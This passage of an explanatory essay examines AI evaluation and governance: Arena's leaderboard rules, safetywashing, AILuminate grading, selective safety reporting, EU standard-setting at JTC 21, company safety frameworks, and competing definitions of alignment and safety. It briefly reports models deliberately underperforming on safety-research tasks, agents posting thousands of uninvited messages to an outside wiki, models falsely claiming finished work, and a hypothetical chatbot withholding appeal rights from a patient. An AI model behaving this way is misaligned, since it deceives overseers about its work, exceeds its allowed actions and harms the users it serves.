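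Arena has since tightened some rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires the model on the leaderboard to match the one the public gets. Scores from private testing count as preliminary until enough new people have voted, and Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But companies may still test several variants privately and receive the results, which Arena does not publish. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time.

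*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026 and that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The October investment was led by Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed, which has a large stake in Anthropic. Arena's owners and customers therefore include companies with a financial interest in the rankings. They don't all want the same model to win, which offers some protection, but a small laboratory that is neither an investor nor a customer has less influence if it thinks the rules are unfair.

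### Safety scores and general ability

A company can also game a safety benchmark without cheating, if the benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is. It can train a larger model, watch the safety score rise, and announce progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, call this practice safetywashing and offer a way to test for it:

1. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale.
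2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best captures the differences between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 per cent, and exactly opposite ones give −100.

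| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, with clear context | Answering questions about social groups | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
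| BBQ, with ambiguous context | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Several well-known safety benchmarks were therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary capability tests. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a developer can't improve this score just by building a bigger model.

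How researchers calculate a benchmark score can matter as much as the topic it covers. A model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and is always 60 per cent confident is perfectly calibrated. A model that answers 90 per cent correctly but is always certain is overconfident, yet it gets a better Brier score, a common measure of forecast quality, because it is right more often. In the simplest version of the score, where lower is better, the overconfident model gets 0.10 and the calibrated one gets 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of miscalibration alone.

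### Objections to the safetywashing test

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capabilities can still be relevant to safety. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is both more capable and safer. The company that can afford the largest model may also have the largest safety team, so both scores would rise for different reasons. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer accidents, but argue that safety research should achieve more than progress in capabilities would have brought anyway.

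The sample was also small. With only 26 models, the uncertainty around Chatbot Arena's 62 per cent runs from roughly 30 to 80 per cent, which includes values that Ren and colleagues would call low. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models came from the same few families. The models are also old now, and a benchmark that tracked capability in 2024 may not do so among newer models that already score close to the maximum.

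Alignment researchers could also object that Chatbot Arena was never a serious test of whether a model would deceive or disobey people. Ren and colleagues included it because developers commonly used it to measure alignment with human preferences. The objection therefore supports part of their complaint, but not the broader suggestion that alignment research is mostly capability research, because a poor test of alignment can't show that the problem of alignment is unimportant.

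Ren and several co-authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with its own views about which research deserves funding. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create both the ETHICS benchmark, which did badly in the analysis, and MACHIAVELLI, which did well, so the method at least did not simply favour his own work.

Some of the same researchers later built MASK, a 2025 benchmark that first identifies a model's beliefs and then checks whether its answers contradict them under pressure. More capable models had more factual knowledge but were not more honest. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, on safety and other topics, which found that more than half either used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave none. A benchmark's low correlation with capability is little help if nobody has established what it measures.

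In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they haven't done. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). OpenAI is an Arena customer, but so are several of its competitors, and nothing suggests that this affected the ranking.

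Such an index can still accidentally favor more capable models. Suppose two models each lie about one in five of their failures. Out of 100 tasks, the stronger model fails 5 and lies once, while the weaker one fails 50 and lies ten times. Counting lies per task would make the stronger model look far more honest, while counting lies per failure would rate them equally. Arena revised the index in November, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) describes clearer criteria for failure and the use of models from several laboratories as judges.

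### Who builds safety benchmarks

Universities, nonprofits and AI companies all build safety benchmarks. Anthropic's researchers created Discrim-Eval, a team from Oxford and OpenAI created TruthfulQA, and a group at New York University created BBQ. A company may know best where its models fail, but it also has a reason to prefer tests of problems it knows how to fix.

Companies can also own the tools that other people's benchmarks depend on. RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of whether models produce hateful text, uses a Google service called Perspective to score the answers. Branford and Kraft note that this service will soon close. Researchers who keep using the test will need another scorer, and their new results may not be comparable with the old ones.

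AILuminate is meant to be a shared safety benchmark for the whole AI industry. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released it in December 2024. Companies pay to be members of MLCommons. Its founding board in 2020 had representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, along with a Harvard professor. Peter Mattson, its president when AILuminate launched, worked at Google. Academics and civil society groups helped design the benchmark, but developers whose models are graded on it help govern MLCommons, which owns it.

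AILuminate's prompts cover 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. MLCommons keeps half of the 24,000 prompts hidden, so companies can practise on the rest without seeing the real test. It grades each system from "poor" to "excellent". To reach the top grade, a system must give unsafe answers less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the other grades depend on a comparison with reference models. If the reference models give unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time, a system that does so 1.5 per cent of the time earns "good". If MLCommons chose safer reference models with a rate of 0.5 per cent, the same system would earn only "fair". MLCommons can therefore raise or lower these grades by changing the reference models. Shared ownership makes it hard for one company to use this power against the others, but offers less protection if they all want an easier test.

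### Which safety scores companies publish

A company can leave out its result even when the test is hidden. Developers usually publish safety results in a system card or model card, a document released with a new model. Most developers now describe tests for dangerous abilities and for resistance to attempts to get around safeguards, but they often design these tests themselves. In 2024 Stanford University's AI Index reported that leading developers tested their models on different safety and fairness benchmarks, which made the models hard to compare. Two companies can both report that their models refused 99 per cent of harmful requests, even if one used obvious requests and the other used clever ones.

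Developers sometimes report a score that sounds more relevant than it is. The BBQ benchmark includes questions with clear context mainly to check whether models can answer at all, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented scores on those questions as evidence of safety. Scores on the ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, would have been more informative.

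A company can also publish the change in a model's failure rate without the rate itself. Google admitted in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash that the model did worse than its predecessor on some internal safety tests. But it gave only the differences, so readers couldn't tell how often either model had failed. An increase of four percentage points could be a rise from 1 per cent to 5 or from 40 to 44.

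OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The opening of the announcement gives exact scores for mathematics, puzzles and cybersecurity, but none for alignment. Two months later, the company reported that Astra quietly did worse work on tasks described as safety research. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but customers who chose Astra in September for its alignment had no common score to check the claim against.

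## Who writes AI safety standards

A technical standard could specify which safety tests every developer must run and how to report the scores, so that no company could publish only the flattering ones. In Europe, where AI standards carry unusual legal weight, a private committee writes them and keeps its membership list confidential. For the most capable models, companies mostly write their own rules, and some laws then require them to follow those rules.

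### From proposal to publication

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of Europe's national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. A European standard passes through six steps, and international standards follow a similar path:

1. A member proposes a standard, or the European Commission requests one. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
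2. A working group of experts, appointed by the national bodies, drafts the text. A convenor runs the meetings and decides when the group has reached consensus.
3. Each national body discusses the draft in a "mirror committee" of its own members and settles on a national position.
4. The public can comment through the national bodies. For the first AI Act standard, DIN (2026) allowed two months, from 20 February to 20 April 2026, and sold the draft from €149.80.
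5. The national bodies vote on the final text, and larger countries' votes count for more.
6. CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

The experts need an employer or a grant to pay for their time. Suppose a working group meets for two hours a week, 45 weeks a year, and each member spends another four hours a week reading and commenting on drafts. Over three years, one standard would take each member 810 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. JTC 21 has had several dozen documents in progress at once. A company can make standards work part of somebody's job, while a lecturer or a patients' group has to fit it around other work and usually pay for the travel.

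*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), says a standard usually takes 18 to 36 months to go from proposal to publication. It adds that staff of big technology companies take part for up to 80 hours a week, a figure that is believable only if it combines the hours of several people.

Companies also gain from supplying the first draft of a standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, describes this in *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will have to change.

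A company with offices in seven countries can join seven national bodies. One anonymous expert told the group that people from seven countries, who all had the same line manager, had raised their hands to make much the same point.

### How a draft becomes law

Since 1985 the EU has written many product laws in two layers. Legislators set general requirements, and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. A standard becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission requests it, approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves, so most will probably follow the standard.

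The AI Act requires a company that sells software for sorting job applications to use suitably representative data, but it doesn't give a number. A working group might draft a rule that the company must check error rates for every ethnic group that makes up at least 5 per cent of applicants. An engineer might then suggest 10 per cent, because results for small groups are unreliable. If 140 of an employer's 2,000 applicants (7 per cent) belong to one group, the change would remove that group from the check. The software could then reject its members unfairly even though the company had followed the standard. The engineer is right about the statistics, but how much protection a minority should get is a political question, and no parliament will have voted on the number.

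The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the European Commission to disclose them. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that the public's right of access begins only when the Official Journal cites the standard. Before then, outsiders can read the draft during the public comment period, though they may have to pay for it. The minutes and other working documents stay private.

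The Commission has some control over the standards. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but don't vote or help with the drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including technical requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament and member states can object to one it has cited.

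Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with hazards such as flammable toys. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights too. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to prescribe processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company may follow every prescribed step for finding bias and still sell a biased system.

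### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory could not get a list of JTC 21's members, so it searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part. It added a few from conference programmes and similar pages, for a total of 143 people.

| Employer or role | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
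| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else, by subtraction | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person there.

The count is a reasonable attempt to study a secretive committee, but it can't establish that industry has a majority. The group could not confirm everyone's membership, and the Commission says JTC 21 has more than 200 experts. If there are exactly 200, and the 143 all belong, companies and consultancies could make up 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the other 57 are. Some kinds of member also seem more likely than others to mention the committee online, though the group sees no reason to think so. A consultant looking for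 clients, for example, has more to gain from advertising it than a civil servant does.

The European Commission's answers have also changed. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman about a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

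Both counts could be right about the same committee. If the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the 54 company employees in the table would make up 38 per cent and everyone else 62 per cent. A self-employed consultant may really be independent, or a company may be paying for every hour they work. Consultants do not have to say publicly whom they represent, and only participants can open the platform that holds the questionnaire's results.

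Counting experts also doesn't show how votes are distributed, because national bodies cast them. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three countries that publish the membership of their AI committees. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the corporate share of members as 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text, so even a complete membership list would show little about who has influence.

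Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position its national committee agreed, but can choose how hard to argue for it. In February 2024, JTC 21 held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission said that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next meeting. Hosting a meeting is weak evidence of influence. The confidentiality rules matter more, because they forbid participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers. A member who sees several employees of one company passing off their view as a consensus therefore can't warn the public by naming them.

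Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards. She also urged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness. Her decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether companies have too much influence inside JTC 21.

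### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Large companies have not won every argument over standards. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Europe did not adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act, although big technology companies pushed hard for this, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. The companies already knew the text, and a single worldwide standard would have been cheaper for them to follow.

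Other members objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. If a hospital's AI system missed one tumour in fifty, a manager following the standard's idea of risk could weigh the missed tumours against the revenue the company would lose by delaying the product. The Act's idea of risk excludes that lost revenue from the assessment.

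The members eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the Act required something different. The Commission separately judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. JTC 21 then produced its own standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing from the start. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) names a convenor who has a fellowship from StandICT, a scheme that pays for people who could not otherwise afford to take part.

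The outcome suggests that companies do not simply dictate European standards, but they still had an effect, since the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level, where company staff are even more dominant, until Europeans tried to use it in a law.

### Expertise and the other participants

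One argument for company participation is that an engineer who has run a large model for two years knows which records the system can keep and which tests break when the software changes. Without that knowledge, a committee may write a requirement that nobody can meet, or one that a developer can satisfy with a meaningless form. Companies will also have to apply the standard, and are more likely to follow one they understand. The Commission therefore rejects the suggestion that JTC 21 should adopt the conflict-of-interest rules that the Commission uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

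Engineers' knowledge is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does little to justify hiding who employs the members, since an engineer would know just as much if her employer's name were public. It also doesn't explain why one company should be represented in several national delegations.

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but no vote. The Commission pays them for work on standards of every kind, from toys to batteries:

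| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65m | Convenes the group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37m | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

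The trade unions' grant would pay for perhaps four or five people across all industries. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the unions, told Corporate Europe Observatory that just collecting feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. Someone at another nonprofit said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents. The four organisations also have no automatic right to attend the international committee, where much of the text originates.

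National standards bodies, which have votes, often make little effort to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part. In a survey in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 member states had no office or contact person to help these groups.

Still, the table shows that a modest grant can secure a good position. Small Business Standards, for example, convenes the group that handles several of the AI Act's main standards. But its members are also businesses, and a small firm that sells AI may want light rules as much as Microsoft does. Academics have no equivalent organisation, and universities seldom promote people for good work on standards.

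### Late standards and postponed duties

JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline for delivering the high-risk standards, and then a second deadline of August 2025. EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It sets out how companies should organise and document their work under Article 17 of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists all the other high-risk standards as still in development, so companies have no harmonised standard yet for risk management, data quality or accuracy.

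In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one reason, along with slow preparations by national governments. Rules for uses such as hiring and policing were due to apply from August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 will therefore lack protections that the original law would have given her.

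Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing delay. They offered no proof, and a new committee with a novel task could easily run late without anyone delaying it. But a long argument benefits any participant who prefers weaker rules, even if they didn't start it for that reason.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan would also make it easier for small firms to take part and allow wider use of specifications written elsewhere. If industry associations wrote those specifications, the EU would save time by relying on texts that consumer groups and unions had even less chance to influence.

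### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these duties. Companies can instead follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

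Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, but only the model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. *Bias baked in* criticised this arrangement during the drafting, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* later argued that big technology companies had used their access to weaken the rules. If a company says in a private workshop that a test would take six months, no university researcher is there to reply that her students ran it in two weeks.

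The study overstates the companies' role when it says they would do most of the work, since the chairs drafted the code. Meta refused to sign the finished code and complained that it went beyond the Act, which suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted. Most other leading developers signed.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the legal duties behind it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

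For the riskiest models, the code requires each company to write a safety and security framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one part of this duty. The company must say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. It must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when it ran short of chips, though "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

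### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might say it won't release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until experts have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. The same company then designs the test, decides how much help is too much, and judges the result. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

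The Frontier Model Forum moves these separate documents closer to a common practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Besides running the research fund described earlier, it brings the companies' safety staff together to compare methods, and publishes reports on what a framework should contain and how to test for dangerous abilities. This lets companies with weak methods learn from those with better ones. But only companies that develop frontier models can join, so no outside group has a seat like the one unions have in JTC 21.

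California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives the frameworks legal force. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. The companies in the Forum can therefore help define the practice by which the public will judge them.

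The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but it doesn't set how strict the framework must be. Suppose one company promises to test every model for 30 days before release, and another promises to test for as long as it considers appropriate. If both test for 20 days, only the first has broken its framework and may be fined. A lawyer at either company would recommend the vaguer wording. For a company that earns $10 billion a year, the maximum fine would be 0.01 per cent of revenue, while under the EU's rule the same company could owe $300 million.

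Before 2026, a company could ignore its own framework and risk only embarrassment. The law now requires it to publish a framework, and a false statement about whether it follows that framework can itself be a violation.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It replaced this promise in February 2026. The new version of the policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it were ahead of its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

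Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace of development. That may be correct, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The original promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. Anyone who had relied on it, such as an employee who joined because of it or an official who saw less need for a law, had no say in the change.

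The revision also added duties, such as publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic's publication of the February and August reports allowed METR to criticize them. Someone who cares mainly about transparency could reasonably prefer the new policy, even though it removed a firm limit on training.

SB 53 did little to prevent this. Anthropic had published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, and the company treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go further. Even if the pause had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons for the change. A harmonised standard is slow to write, but no single company can change it alone.

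### Pledges and drafts in Washington

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act and has relied largely on voluntary agreements. Under one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The two companies have since given them access on quite different terms.

A separate federal arrangement is harder to judge. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked President Trump to publish the framework. The coalition supported careful review but objected to a confidential process. Some tests may need to stay secret, since a company could train its model to pass them, but the rules on who reviews what and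 what happens if a model fails do not.

NIST, the federal standards agency, has tried to change who writes the first draft of a standard. In 2025 it began a pilot project called "zero drafts", in which NIST asks the public for ideas, writes a preliminary text, and offers that text to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics were how to document models and datasets, and how to test and evaluate AI systems. Both individuals and companies can send NIST comments without joining a committee or paying a fee.

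A zero draft weakens the advantage of a company that arrives with its internal policy already written, but a company that can afford to stay for the next three years still has an advantage. Once NIST hands over the draft, the standards body follows its usual process, in which members can rewrite any of the text.

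## Who defines alignment, safety and general intelligence

Anyone who writes a standard, a law or a call for grant proposals has to define its terms. Under California's frontier AI law, a danger to 60 people can count as catastrophic, while a danger to 40 usually does not. This threshold affects what companies must plan for and which employees the law protects. The definitions of "alignment", "safety", "general intelligence" and "frontier AI" similarly affect funding, attention and legal duties.

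### Three meanings of alignment

People who call an AI system aligned may mean that it respects human values, that it does what its user intends, or that it follows rules its developer has written down. Suppose a health insurer runs a chatbot on another company's model. The insurer tells the chatbot not to mention that patients can appeal a refused claim unless they ask about appeals. The insurer then refuses to pay for a woman's scan, and she asks the chatbot what she can do. It answers, truthfully, that she can pay for the scan herself or ask her doctor about a cheaper test.

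| Definition of alignment | Is the chatbot aligned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It acts in accordance with human values | Probably not | Most people would think it wrong to hide the appeal from her |
| It does what the user intends | No | She wanted to know all her options |
| It follows the developer's written specification | Yes, if the specification lets businesses restrict topics | It obeyed a permitted instruction |

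Under the written specification, a higher alignment score can mean more harm. Suppose 1,000 patients ask the same question, and 400 of them would win an appeal if the chatbot told them they could appeal. If the chatbot obeys the insurer's rule 90 per cent of the time, 360 of them will miss their scans. If another chatbot obeys it 99 per cent of the time, 396 will miss them, yet that chatbot counts as better aligned. The developer could reverse this ranking without changing either chatbot, by adding a sentence to the specification that requires chatbots to mention appeals.

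If alignment means doing what the user wants, a chatbot is aligned when it writes messages that a man has requested to frighten his former wife. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, because an AI system could satisfy one and violate another. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind researchers, raises the question of whether developers should also consider the interests of people other than the user.

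Defining alignment in terms of "human values" is difficult because people disagree about values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises the usual definition for leaving open whose values count. Gabriel thinks people should look for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to prove which morality is true. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which procedure is fair.

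### How OpenAI uses the word

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, says the company trains them "to align to the principles in the Model Spec". One of its goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. However, OpenAI's product documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a check on whether an agent correctly interprets its user's instructions.

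OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models should follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's firmest rules outrank instructions from the businesses that use its models, and those businesses generally outrank users. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be making moral judgements for everyone who used them. That is a serious argument, though the insurer's chatbot shows that obedience can cause harm. The Model Spec might not permit the insurer's rule, because it includes protections for users, such as defaults on truthfulness and a commitment to optimise answers for their benefit instead of revenue.

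The large advantage of a written specification over "human values" is that outsiders can read it, test a model against it and complain about a particular sentence. OpenAI publishes scores for how well its models comply with its specification, and believes the scores show real improvements in alignment. It attributes a small part of the gain to testing older models against newer rules.

Researchers have a practical reason to prefer definitions based on intended behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that scientists don't yet know whether today's models have coherent goals or values. Much research therefore treats alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which is easier to test but doesn't specify whose intentions count.

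The choice also affects which incidents the public hears about. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then wrote its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the framework counts unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does harm.

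By this definition, an agent that posts uninvited on a wiki nobody reads is misaligned. The insurer's chatbot may not be, even if hundreds of patients lose their scans, because it followed the insurer's instructions. Großmann gives a good reason to distinguish harm from misalignment. If every bad outcome counted as misalignment, people could always decide afterwards that the outcome was unintended, and nobody could test the claim. But a company that reports only misalignment will leave out harm its models cause by following instructions, so it needs to report that harm separately.

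*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites a harsher criticism from the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that presenting misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers avoid accountability. The insurer's case supports part of this, because an investigator who looks only for a fault in the model may overlook the manager who wrote the rule. The case doesn't show that the threat to survival is imaginary, or that researchers who study it mean to protect anyone from accountability.

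Researchers who agree that they work on alignment may still have incompatible goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes between getting AI systems to do tasks reliably, avoiding damage to society, and preventing AI systems from taking over. Stopping a model from inventing facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but someone who fears a takeover may object that it also makes a dangerous system more competent. A foundation that offers money for "alignment" without specifying which goal it means could fund projects that work against each other.

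### Narrow and broad definitions of safety

The dispute over "safety" is mostly about which harms count. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) criticised companies that were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. It appeared shortly after the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson argued that a purely technical agenda was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" one, which also studies the people and institutions around a system. For example, a hospital's software may be safe only if nurses have time to check its advice, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

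The American government initially took a similar view. In a speech quoted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* by Chen (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, as Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*.

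Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans are different problems and need different names. He also suspected that researchers on bias wanted to broaden the term to weaken work against extinction. Alondra Nelson replied that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad, and that the British were the ones trying to narrow it. Albergotti sided with the narrower view. He compared the broad definition to asking the agency that prevents workplace injuries to also handle discrimination and carbon emissions, and warned that it would expose work on bioweapons to partisan arguments about bias.

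Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour a broad definition of AI safety, respond to the fear that it would draw attention away from catastrophes. Under their definition, projects compete on how much harm they are likely to prevent. Suppose an institute can fund only one of two projects. A safeguard would reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people by one in 100,000, which saves ten lives on average. Correcting a hospital's software would save 15. The institute would choose the software project under a broad definition but would not consider it under a narrow one. If the safeguard instead reduced the chance by one in 10,000, it would save 100 lives on average, and the institute would choose it under either definition.

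Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the broad definition shifts the argument from which topics belong to the field to whose estimates to believe. That is still an improvement, because people have to defend their estimates openly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also oppose restricting the field to engineering, which would exclude philosophy and much work on governance. They want companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to accept proposals that don't mention catastrophe. Their definition mostly leaves out questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for people harmed by a system.

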